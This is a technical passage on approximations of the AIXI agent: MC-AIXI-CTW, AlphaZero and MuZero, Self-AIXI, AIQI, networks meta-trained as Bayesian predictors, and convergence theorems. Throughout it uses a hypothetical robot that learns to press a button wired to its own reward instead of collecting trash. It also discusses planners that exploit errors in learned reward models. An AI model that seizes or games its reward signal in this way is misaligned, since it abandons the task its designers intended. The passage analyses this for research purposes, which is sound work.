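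MC-AIXI-CTW writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next observation and reward one bit at a time. To use a suffix tree, it reads the string backwards from the latest bit and follows the matching branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. A small tree might have three leaves, for histories ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. The code for the tree's shape has a 1 wherever the tree splits and a 0 wherever it stops before the maximum depth. If that depth is 3, the code is the five bits 10100, so this tree has a weight of 1/32. A tree with no splits, which gives the same probability for every history, has a weight of 1/2.

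A leaf that has seen a zeros and b ones gives the next bit a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) of being 1. If the robot's reward is a single bit, a tree with a separate leaf for pressing gives a probability of 1/2 that the first press will be rewarded, and 0.1 after four unrewarded presses. The initial 1/2 is much higher than the credence of 1/33 that kept AIXI from pressing the button, although the mixture also contains trees that do not distinguish pressing from other actions.

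The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth. There are 458,330 of depth five or less, and most of the experiments used depths of 64 or 96. The agent handles them with context tree weighting, an algorithm for predicting binary sequences that gives MC-AIXI-CTW the last part of its name. The algorithm keeps one full tree and calculates a number P for each node n above the maximum depth:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

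KT is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that arrived in that context, and n0 and n1 are the contexts that extend one bit further back. The formula gives half the weight to stopping at this node and half to splitting it. Expanding the formula at the root produces one term for each possible tree. Each term has a factor of ½ for every decision to split or stop, and these factors multiply to $2^{-\Gamma(T)}$. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so at depth five, updating six nodes in effect updates all 458,330 trees.

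If what happens next depends, in an unchanging way, only on a fixed number of recent steps, and the trees are deep enough to cover those steps, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with time. These conditions amount to the grain of truth condition again, for a far smaller class of environments than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent is self-optimising in such environments if no mistake is irreversible, but they concede that this argument is not completely rigorous.

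### Monte Carlo tree search

To plan, the agent runs simulated futures from its present history and uses them to grow a search tree. Each simulation follows the existing tree to its edge, adds a new node there, and continues with random actions until it reaches the horizon. The agent then adds the total reward to a running average at every node on the path. This is *Monte Carlo tree search*. The agent has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions that it has hardly tried, so at each node h it picks the action a with the highest value of

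$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward so far, divided by the horizon m and the range of possible rewards (α to β) to put it on a common scale. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, where N counts simulations and C sets the bonus's size. Suppose that, after 100 simulations, trash has a scaled average of 0.5 over 80 attempts and the button has 0.45 over 20. With C = 1, trash scores 0.74 and the button 0.93, so the next simulation starts with the button.

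The agent draws simulated observations from the mixture of suffix trees and updates the mixture within each simulation. If a simulated press produces a reward, the agent treats the button as more likely to work in the rest of that simulation. The search can therefore value a trial press for the information it provides, as AIXI's expectimax does. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the full expectimax values for the chosen horizon, and the effect of the random continuations disappears.

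In practice, this was not enough, because Veness and colleagues used horizons of only 2 to 12 steps. A robot that looks four steps ahead will test a harmless button only if its credence in the wire exceeds 1/5, however long it will run. They therefore made the agent act at random with a probability that started close to 1 and slowly fell. In the largest experiment, this probability was still about 0.37 after 100,000 steps.

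### Results and limits of MC-AIXI-CTW

The agent had to learn nine small problems without knowing their rules. In Tiger, for example, one of two doors hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening the first gives a reward of 10, and opening the second gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold gives a reward of 30, but the agent starts in a chair, can learn from listening only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door.

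For eight of the problems, Veness and colleagues report what the agent needed for near-optimal play. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each first action many times, then acts at random, and picks the first action with the best average result.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward with tree search | Average reward with simpler planner |
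| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
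| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner earned about as much as an agent that always listens. In the other problems, the quality of the learned model mattered more than deep planning. The poker result is close to the theoretical maximum of 1/18 per round against an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy.

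Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier agents that also learn a model from their history. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem compared, although the team wrote the rival implementations themselves and plotted the scores without listing them. The gap was clearest in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that an earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW played optimally within a million steps, whereas Active-LZ was still suboptimal after a hundred million, according to its developers' published results. Active-LZ could not attempt noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it goes through all 19,683 possible observations at each step.

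The ninth problem was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. These failures may be partly because its memory is short. Each step takes up 26 bits, so its 96-bit context covers less than four steps.

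Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A context of 96 bits holds only 12 pixels of an ordinary greyscale image. Deeper trees need only proportionally more computing time, but they need prohibitive amounts of experience, because the estimate at each leaf is based only on histories that match its context bit for bit. Two images of the same trash in slightly different light can end up at different leaves and share only the cruder estimates nearer the root. The agent approximates AIXI's formula closely, but for a class of models too narrow for most of the world.

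### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's board-game programs kept the tree search and replaced most of the rest with a neural network, which can generalise between similar positions. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both programs are given the rules, so, like Hutter's AIμ, they can plan without having to learn how their environment works.

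For any position s, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Each simulation moves down the tree by picking the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves to which the network gives a high probability, and shrinks as the search tries them. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the network's estimate v into every node on the path, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW plays on at random. If the simulated game has ended, the program uses the actual result instead of v. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations for each move of its training games.

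The program then plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most. At the end of the game, it has a record of every position, the share of visits π that each move received, and the result z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the choices of the search, which are usually better than the network's own. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

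In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network always played its most probable move and was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search. The network alone therefore played at a professional level, but by the Elo formula it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program. This comparison understates the role of search, because the network learned its moves by imitating searches.

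MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, plays without a simulator of the rules. One part of its network turns recent observations into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third gives move probabilities and a value estimate for each internal state, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on these predictions. In training, MuZero replays five real actions at a time and adjusts all three parts so that their predictions match the rewards that followed, the later results, and the choices of the search. The internal state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or the board.

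MuZero is closer to AIXI than AlphaZero is, because it has to learn how its environment works. However, it learns a single model, while AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of models. A MuZero robot that had only ever collected trash would have a single guess about what the button does, so its search would give no extra value to pressing the button just to find out. MuZero relies on random noise in its choices for exploration.

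### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge describes the division of labour between search and network in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimiser works out the best action afresh in each situation. An *amortised* optimiser learns from many solved cases how to get from a situation to an action, and then applies what it has learned. If J is the quantity to maximise and f is a network with parameters φ, the direct optimiser computes

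$$a^*=\arg\max_a J(s,a)$$

for each new situation s. The amortised one computes

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),a_i\big)$$

once, where L measures how far the network's answers are from the solutions aᵢ in the training data. From then on, it simply outputs $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The cost of training is spread over all later uses, which is where the word "amortised" comes from.

AIXI is a purely direct optimiser. AlphaZero combines direct optimisation in its search with amortised optimisation in its network. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the essay, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Agents that do no planning lie near the amortised end.

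With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, but an amortised one finds only the best summary of its data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, and its behaviour in a new position can differ arbitrarily from anything it did before. A chess network without search needs millions of games to train on, and how well it plays in a new position depends on how well it generalises from them. One commenter objected that extra computation can also be used to generate more data, which with enough exploration could cover everything a search would find. Generating more data narrows the difference for systems that train on their own games, as AlphaZero does, but not for a network whose training has ended.

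Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct search with amortisation, relying mostly on amortisation because direct search takes so much computation in open-ended settings. He is highly uncertain about this.

### Whether AlphaZero optimises reward

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, and Alex Turner disagreed in 2024 about whether such a hybrid has reward as its target. Gwern argues that it does, because tree search converges. If the search runs long enough, the tree becomes the complete game tree, every line ends in the game's true result, and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache that saves time but does not change what the search computes.

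Turner replies that training an evaluator on a reward and then searching with it does not make the whole system optimise that reward. The evaluator has learned to give high scores to whatever accompanied reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He would agree with Gwern about a system in which most of the optimisation came from explicit search on the reward itself, as in AIXI. He does not think AlphaZero is like this, because it was still extremely good without search.

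The convergence that Gwern relies on is a fact about the limit, and no computer will ever search the complete tree of chess or Go. What matters for a real system is how far the search gets before the network's estimate takes over. Suppose the robot trained in a room where every step of trash paid 0.5, and its evaluator still values any future at 0.5 per step. It then receives the correct rules for a new room, where the first five presses pay nothing and every later press pays 1. With 20 steps left, trash earns 10 and pressing throughout earns 15. A search that looks d steps ahead, for d between 5 and 20, values pressing at

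$$(d-5)+0.5\,(20-d)$$

This exceeds 10 only if d is greater than 10. With the same evaluator and rules, a robot that looks eight steps ahead keeps collecting trash, as Turner's description suggests, while one that looks 11 steps ahead goes to the button, as Gwern's suggests.

On Gwern's account, more search time should move behaviour towards the true reward and away from anything that only used to accompany it. A wrong evaluator should make the system slower or weaker but leave its target unchanged. Further training should also correct the evaluator, since its estimates come from the reward. On Turner's account, a wrong evaluator should continue to shape behaviour wherever the search does not reach real outcomes, which is almost everywhere in the opening of a chess game. One could test this by changing the winning condition in AlphaZero's rules, freezing the network, and varying the number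 of simulations. Both accounts allow for some correction near the end of the game, so the informative result would be how early it appears.

Gwern's evidence is how programs that use tree search play. They give up pieces or territory when ahead if this makes the win safer, and take large risks when behind, because the search averages wins and losses rather than margins. This is good evidence that such programs do not simply try to capture pieces, but it does not favour Gwern's view over Turner's. An evaluator that had learned to value winning would produce the same style, and Turner counts winning itself among the possible correlates of reward. AlphaZero's search cannot find a way to get reward without winning, such as tampering with how the computer records the result, because its simulated games contain only the board.

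MuZero fits Gwern's argument less well. Its search uses predicted rewards and values throughout, even beyond the end of a game, so a longer search converges on the best plan according to the learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, the learned model still worked in searches about a hundred times longer than those in training, and that MuZero matched a player that used the exact rules. In Atari games, search helped less, and its benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The network did well there even without search. They suggest that errors in the learned model may explain the difference.

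### Planners and learned rewards

A planner needs a reward for every future it considers, including futures that have never happened. The rules of chess supply this reward, but most real tasks have no equivalent, so the designer has to train a reward model on examples. In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Millidge argues that the planner then becomes an adversary of the reward model. It searches for plans with the highest predicted reward, and some plans score highly only because the model is wrong about them. Such errors are easiest to find in situations far from the training examples.

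More search makes this worse. Suppose that ordinary plans are all worth 0.5 and strange plans are worth nothing. The reward model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for ordinary plans and 0.3 for strange ones. If the planner compares ten plans of each kind, the highest estimate averages about 0.65 for ordinary plans and 0.46 for strange ones, so it will usually choose an ordinary plan. If it compares a thousand of each, the averages are about 0.82 and 0.97, so it will usually choose a strange plan and get nothing.

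Gwern's convergence argument therefore depends on where the reward comes from. A longer search brings a program with exact rules closer to maximising the true reward, but it can lead a planner with a learned reward model away from that goal. Errors in a learned model of the environment can have the same effect even if the reward function is perfect.

This problem doesn't appear in AIXI's formula because the formula averages predicted rewards over the whole mixture. If one program predicts a high reward for a strange plan, that prediction counts only in proportion to the program's weight. Given its prior, AIXI has no reason to expect its chosen plan to earn less than predicted, though the prediction may still be wrong if the prior is bad. A planner with a single learned reward model has no such average to limit the effect of that model's errors.

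Self-play partly protects AlphaZero from errors in its network's evaluations. If the network overrates some type of position, the search steers towards it, the program loses, and training lowers the estimate. A planner with a frozen reward model never gets this correction. Millidge mentions two partial remedies for learned models: enough exploration, and a penalty for plans that depart too far from an earlier policy.

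He also finds this partly reassuring, because a planner that exploits errors in its reward model ends up taking incoherent actions fitted to noise rather than pursuing a coherent alien goal. The quality of the reward model would then limit how effectively the system can optimise. The essay offers no experiments on this, and incoherent actions can still be harmful, since the robot would only have to press a button that ends all reward once.

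## Universal agents that do not plan, and networks trained on many tasks

AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW and AlphaZero all search through possible futures before they act. Most learning systems in use do not, so AIXI would be a poor model of them if only searching agents could approach it. Two theoretical agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, suggest that search is not essential. Each takes the action with the highest predicted return and relies on learning to make the predictions accurate.

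### Self-AIXI

When AIXI evaluates a press of the button, it works out the best way to continue after each possible result. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that skips this step and predicts how it will in fact continue. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments ξ and adds a mixture of policies ζ, which it updates on its own past actions:

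$$\zeta(a\,|\,h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\,|\,h)\,\pi(a\,|\,h)$$

Here ω(π|h) is the agent's credence, after history h, that it is following policy π. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected return in ξ if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected return. By this estimate, the chosen action is never worse than what ζ predicted. The agent then updates ζ on that action, so the next prediction starts from a slightly better policy. AlphaZero improves in a similar way when its network learns to imitate the choices of its search, and Catt and colleagues wanted to explain theoretically why such methods work.

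The robot shows how the two agents differ. Suppose that it has always collected trash, gives the wire a credence of 0.2, and has a discount factor of 0.9. AIXI would press the button, since its threshold is 1/11. Self-AIXI's decision also depends on the probability q that it would keep pressing after a success, as opposed to going back to the trash. A first press is worth

$$0.45+0.2\,(0.1+0.45\,q)$$

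and this exceeds the 0.5 from collecting trash only if q is above 1/3. A robot that has never had a successful press has no direct evidence about q.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of Self-AIXI's value from AIXI's goes to zero under two assumptions. The first is that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is that the shortfall after the worst possible next action is, on average, less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. At γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11 per cent larger. They conjecture that the second assumption holds except in some exotic classes of environments.

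Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects to both assumptions. The Self-AIXI paper gives no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, although he thinks this gap is easy to fill. He considers the second assumption more serious because it essentially assumes the conclusion. In his example, an agent on one island wants to reach a better one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that is unsure whether it would swim may never jump, and so never find out.

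To make the objection precise, suppose that staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the other island 1 per step, and drowning 0 forever, and that the jump itself takes one step without reward. At γ = 0.9, jumping has a predicted return of 0.9q, where q is now the agent's credence that it would swim, so the agent jumps only if q is above 5/9. As long as it stays, its predicted return is 0.4 below the best possible, and after a jump it would be 1 − q below. The condition requires 1 − q to be less than 0.4/0.9, which again means that q is above 5/9. In this case, assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy is the same as assuming that it jumps.

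Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well. He later marked the proof as broken and doubts the theorem is true as stated.

The experiments in the original paper are only weak evidence about agents without search, because the agent that Catt and colleagues tested still used tree search. They took MC-AIXI-CTW and replaced the random actions in its simulations with predictions of its own behaviour. In a single run of 10,000 steps on each of five problems, this version did clearly better than the original on three and about equally well on two. In Tiger, for example, its average reward at the end was 0.5 per step, against −0.29 for the original. Predicting its own actions evidently made the search more efficient.

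### AIQI: predicting returns directly

AIQI, the agent that Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, has no model of the environment either. It predicts only its own return. To do this, it adds up the discounted rewards over the next H steps and rounds the sum down to one of M levels:

$$z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

With M = 1,000 and H = 66, a robot that collects trash at every step gets a return of 0.4995, which AIQI records as 0.499. A Bayesian mixture ψ of return-predictors, built in the same way as AIXI's mixture of environments, gives the probability of each level after each action. AIQI's estimate of an action's value is the average

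$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\,|\,h,a)$$

With probability τ it picks any action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. This is the *ε-greedy* rule, with the exploration rate written as τ because ε has another use here.

The return from an action is known only H steps later, so the history always lacks the most recent returns. AIQI therefore keeps N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each receives all actions, observations and rewards, but the return for only every Nth step. At step t, AIQI uses the predictor whose latest recorded return is for step t − N. All H rewards in that return have arrived by step t.

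In the wired room, a robot running AIQI starts out collecting trash for a return of about 0.5. Eventually it presses the button at random and then goes back to collecting trash, and the return after that press is about 0.55. After enough random presses, the predictor gives pressing a higher value than collecting trash, and the robot begins to press deliberately. Each press then tends to be followed by more presses, so the recorded returns rise towards 1. The robot never represents the wire or considers a plan, but it still aims at reward because it compares only returns.

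AIQI's theorem says that if ψ has a grain of truth, the shortfall from the optimal value eventually stays within any chosen margin ε, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. Kim and Lee call this strong asymptotic ε-optimality. AIXI lacks it for small ε, as does every other deterministic agent, whereas AIQI acts at random now and then. The margin determines how the parameters must be set. With a discount factor of 0.9, the conditions come to the following:

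| Parameter | Condition | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration rate τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Return levels M | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Horizon H | long enough that $\gamma^H$ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10 | 66 | 88 |
| Period N | at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ | 104 | 147 |

The grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet for AIQI than for AIXI. The mixture must contain the true distribution of returns, which depends on AIQI's future behaviour, and that behaviour depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee solve this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth would use the same device to supply Self-AIXI with a suitable class of policies. This construction shows that the condition can be met without contradiction,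 but a practical predictor with a fixed set of simple hypotheses will usually not meet it.

### From one step to the whole future

AIQI only ever compares its current actions, so the proof has to show that getting each single choice right is enough. Kim and Lee define the *one-step gap* g(h) as the most that the agent could gain by changing how it acts now and then going back to its own policy. They relate it to the full shortfall D(h) from the optimal value:

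$$D(h)\le g(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(h')\right]$$

The next history h′ is the one that follows the action on which the optimal policy's value and the agent's own value differ most. The inequality holds because whatever the agent fails to gain now, beyond the one-step gap, it must be losing later. Applying it again to D(h′), and so on for L steps, gives

$$D(h)\le\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g(h_l)\right]+\gamma^{L}$$

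where $h_l$ is the history after l such steps. The last term stands for everything beyond step L, and it shrinks as L grows. If the one-step gap is at most 0.01 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the total shortfall is at most 0.1.

The difficulty is the word "everywhere", because the sum includes histories that another policy would produce and that AIQI might hardly ever visit. For the agent on the island, these include histories in which it is in the water. Self-AIXI's proof needed its doubtful assumption at this point, but AIQI does not need it because it sometimes acts at random. If there are three actions and τ is 0.001, every action has a probability of at least 1/3,000 at each step, so every finite sequence of actions has some chance of being taken. AIQI's predictions become accurate for its own future as a whole, which would be impossible if they stayed badly wrong about any of these histories.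 The period N has to exceed H so that the predictor remains usable along such a history without waiting for an unfinished return.

For ε = 0.1, the proof splits the allowed error into three parts: 0.02 for everything beyond the 39th step, 0.06 for random actions, rounding, and the rewards after the horizon H, and 0.02 for mistakes in prediction. Kim and Lee show that the same argument works for Self-AIXI if it also sometimes acts at random. This repairs the earlier result but introduces a small permanent loss.

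### What the AIQI theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. In the proof, an error in the predictor can grow by a factor of 3,000 with each step of a detour, and a detour can have up to 39 steps. With three actions and the parameters for ε = 0.1, the guarantee begins only when the predicted and true probabilities of every event differ by less than about $10^{-136}$. AIQI may well perform better than the proof guarantees, but the theorem gives no reason to expect good behaviour within any realistic time.

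It also does not protect the agent from traps. In the room where pressing an unwired button ends all reward, random exploration alone gives AIQI a less than 4 per cent chance of going 10,000 steps without pressing it. After a press, no policy can earn any reward, so AIQI still counts as optimal.

The optimality theorem also does not apply to a learner that has to use data from other agents, because it covers only histories that AIQI produces itself. In the version that Kim and Lee use, self-optimisation requires an agent to find the best policy from a history that another policy produced. AIXI does this whenever any agent can, but AIQI may fail. Suppose that a task repeats every two steps. Starting with action A and repeating it gives a reward of 1, starting with A and then switching gives 0, and starting with anything else gives 0.2. The recorded policy repeats A only 10 per cent of the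 time after starting with it. In the record, starting with A therefore gives 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from starting with anything else, so AIQI avoids A. AIXI would learn the rule from the same record and play A twice. At a discount factor of 0.5, AIQI's shortfall is at least 0.175.

The theory also assumes a perfect Bayesian predictor over a very broad class, which no computer can run and no neural network is known to match. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this sets aside practical problems such as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. "Model-free" means less here than it does for a practical algorithm, because a return-predictor in a broad enough class could simulate the environment internally. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs no separate world model, but not that it can do without the information such a model would contain.

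Kim and Lee built a computable version using context tree weighting, the method that MC-AIXI-CTW uses to predict its environment. In eight runs on each of three small problems, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time, because it does no search and so decides much faster. MC-AIXI-CTW ran with few simulations per decision, only 40 on the 4 × 4 grid, which is fewer than Veness and colleagues had used. The experiments show that avoiding search saves time, but they do not test the theorem, because they set N equal to H, which the theorem does not allow at such margins.

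### Networks trained on many tasks

Neural networks can come to behave like Bayesian agents without anyone programming them to, if they have a memory and are trained on many different tasks. In a network with memory, such as a transformer or the older recurrent type called an LSTM, the outputs depend on everything earlier in the sequence, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

Suppose that each training task is a series of tosses of one coin. Half of the coins are fair and half have two heads, and the network isn't told which kind it has. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each actual result. The same weights are used for both kinds of coin, so the network can do well only by using the tosses so far to infer which kind it probably has. After one head, a two-headed coin is twice as likely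 as a fair one, so the best prediction gives another head a probability of 5/6. After three heads that probability is 17/18, and once a tail appears it is 1/2 for all later tosses.

In general, if task τ appears in training with frequency w(τ), the predictor with the lowest average loss is

$$\sum_{\tau}w(\tau\,|\,x_{<t})\;p(x_t\,|\,\tau,x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence so far and w(τ|x) is the probability of the task given that sequence. This is the Bayesian mixture again, with training frequencies as the prior weights. Any other predictor has a higher average loss, so training pushes the network towards this one. The costly work of Bayesian updating moves into the training phase, and afterwards the network only has to run forwards. It is a case of what Millidge calls amortised optimisation.

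The reasoning extends to actions if training raises the return. Suppose 20 per cent of the training rooms have a wire and each episode lasts ten steps. The average rewards are then the same as for AIXI with a credence of 0.2 in a wire and ten steps left. A network that reached the best policy for these rooms would therefore test the button first, as AIXI does, but without searching when it chooses. In episodes of two steps it would leave the button alone, as AIXI would.

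*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) is a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, mostly of their own earlier work. It traces this argument to Ortega and colleagues (2019). Mikulik and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration in 2020. They trained LSTMs on coins with different biases, and the networks' predictions for new coins matched those of an exact Bayesian predictor. The networks' internal states also corresponded to the Bayesian predictor's running counts of heads and tails. On simple *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs, training also produced Bayes-optimal choices.

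Later experiments used harder sequences. According to the same review, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose bias changes at unknown moments. Over 256 tosses, the total loss of the networks and the exact Bayesian method differed by about a hundredth of a nat, the unit of log loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues then used sequences generated by suffix trees. Context tree weighting is the exact solution for these sequences, and large transformers and LSTMs matched it almost perfectly.

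The match depends on the test sequences resembling the training sequences. When the suffix-tree sequences were 1,024 steps long, four times the training length, the LSTMs did somewhat worse and the transformers failed completely. Context tree weighting works equally well at any length. The Bayesian argument applies only to a perfectly trained network on its training distribution, and elsewhere the network's behaviour depends on its architecture. Even within the distribution, a network that is too small or has not finished training can fall short of the Bayesian solution.

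### Approximating universal prediction

A network trained in this way gets its prior from its training tasks. If those tasks were the outputs of random programs, the prior would be close to Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random bits as programs on a universal computer and trained networks on the outputs. A program of length ℓ is then sampled with probability $2^{-\ell}$, the weight that AIXI gives it. They had to limit the length and running time of the programs, but they prove that the resulting distribution approaches Solomonoff's as the limits rise.

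Most random programs print something trivial, such as a string of zeros, which makes this training inefficient. Grau Moya and colleagues also prove that the programs need not be sampled uniformly. The prior stays universal under any computable sampling rule that gives every finite program a nonzero probability, provided that this probability approaches zero as programs get longer. According to the review, a simple sampling rule that took the preceding symbols into account increased the share of useful programs 137-fold. Networks trained on this data also did better on algorithmic tasks they had not been trained for.

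The review concludes that training a large network to predict human text, code and mathematics should approximate universal prediction, with a strong bias towards human material, because this data comes from a vast variety of processes. Data compression provides some support, since a good predictor is also a good compressor. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0 per cent of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0 per cent. The specialised formats PNG and FLAC compressed them to 61.7 and 30.3 per cent respectively.

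These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of data it compressed. When the model's size is included, ordinary compressors do better. The result is still good evidence that the model can pick up patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data, but this falls well short of universality. Transformers have a limited context, and no collection of human text includes the output of every program. Falck and colleagues also found that leading language models systematically violate a condition that Bayesian predictions must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. The review attributes such deviations to the difference between real networks and fully trained ideal ones. This is possible, but it means that the theory cannot be used to determine how Bayesian any particular model is.

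Chess gives a clearer example of a network playing without search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on positions from ten million games, each labelled with an evaluation by the chess engine Stockfish. Without external search, it played strongly and solved difficult puzzles it had never seen, though even with 270 million parameters it did not fully match Stockfish. However, Jenner and colleagues found signs that another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, represents future positions in its intermediate layers, so a system that runs no search program may still have learned to do something like search.

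### Whether training leads to AIXI

These results bear on AIXI Labs' claim that long-horizon continual learners approach some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. The group argues that textbook reinforcement learning is a worse guide to such systems, because its guarantees usually require that the agent can recover from any mistake. A powerful agent in the real world has to generalise well enough to avoid traps it has never fallen into, and this problem can at least be stated in the AIXI framework. The group also points out that AI has succeeded by using learned heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case. It considers today's systems more similar to AIXI than to textbook algorithms, and one member calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

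As the commenter on the group's announcement pointed out, it is one thing to define a sequence of agents that tends towards AIXI, and another for popular training methods to follow such a sequence. AIQI supports the first claim. Choosing ever smaller margins ε gives a series of agents, none of which plans, that eventually come ever closer to Bayes-optimal value. (Yegon Kim, who devised AIQI with Juho Lee, is now a research fellow at AIXI Labs.)

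Even this sequence tends towards AIXI only in a limited sense. In the room with the potentially fatal button, AIXI never presses it if its credence in the wire is 0.4, while every agent in the sequence eventually presses it by accident. From then on, the AIQI agents do as well as AIXI would in the same ruined position, so they have the right value in the limit. But they differ from AIXI in cases involving traps, which AIXI Labs considers central.

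The second claim needs much stronger assumptions. Training across tasks pushes a network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour for the tasks its developers chose, with the frequencies of those tasks as its prior. That prior may give no weight to many computable environments, while AIXI's gives some weight to all of them. If no training room had a wire, for example, the best policy for those rooms is to collect trash, and training does not determine what the robot would do when it first saw a wire. To follow a path towards AIXI, training would also have to cover ever longer horizons, and the networks would have to come close to the best possible policy. The results proved about Self-AIXI and AIQI do not show that gradient training meets either condition.

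The commenter doubts the second claim and would find it informative to see a sequence of agents that starts with one trained in separate episodes, as is done today, and ends with one that behaves like AIXI, each with a longer horizon than the last. Neither the commenter nor AIXI Labs has produced such a sequence.

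## Convergence theorems for the algorithms in use

AIQI's guarantee depends on a predictor that nobody can run. The learning algorithms in use have their own guarantees, called convergence theorems. Under such a theorem, if an algorithm runs forever and certain conditions hold, its estimates or its policy approach the best possible. These theorems are the most formal reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce reward-maximising behaviour, but they apply to real training only if it meets their conditions.

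The classical theorems assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair.

### Value iteration

Value iteration calculates the best action values when the environment is already known. It starts from any table Q and repeatedly recalculates every entry:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

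This is the Bellman equation with the best next action in place of the one the policy would choose. The robot's wired room has one state. If both entries start at 0 and γ is 0.9, the first sweep gives 0.1 for the button and 0.05 for trash, and the second gives 0.19 and 0.14. The entries approach 1 and 0.95, which are the returns from pressing the button forever and from collecting trash once and then pressing the button forever.

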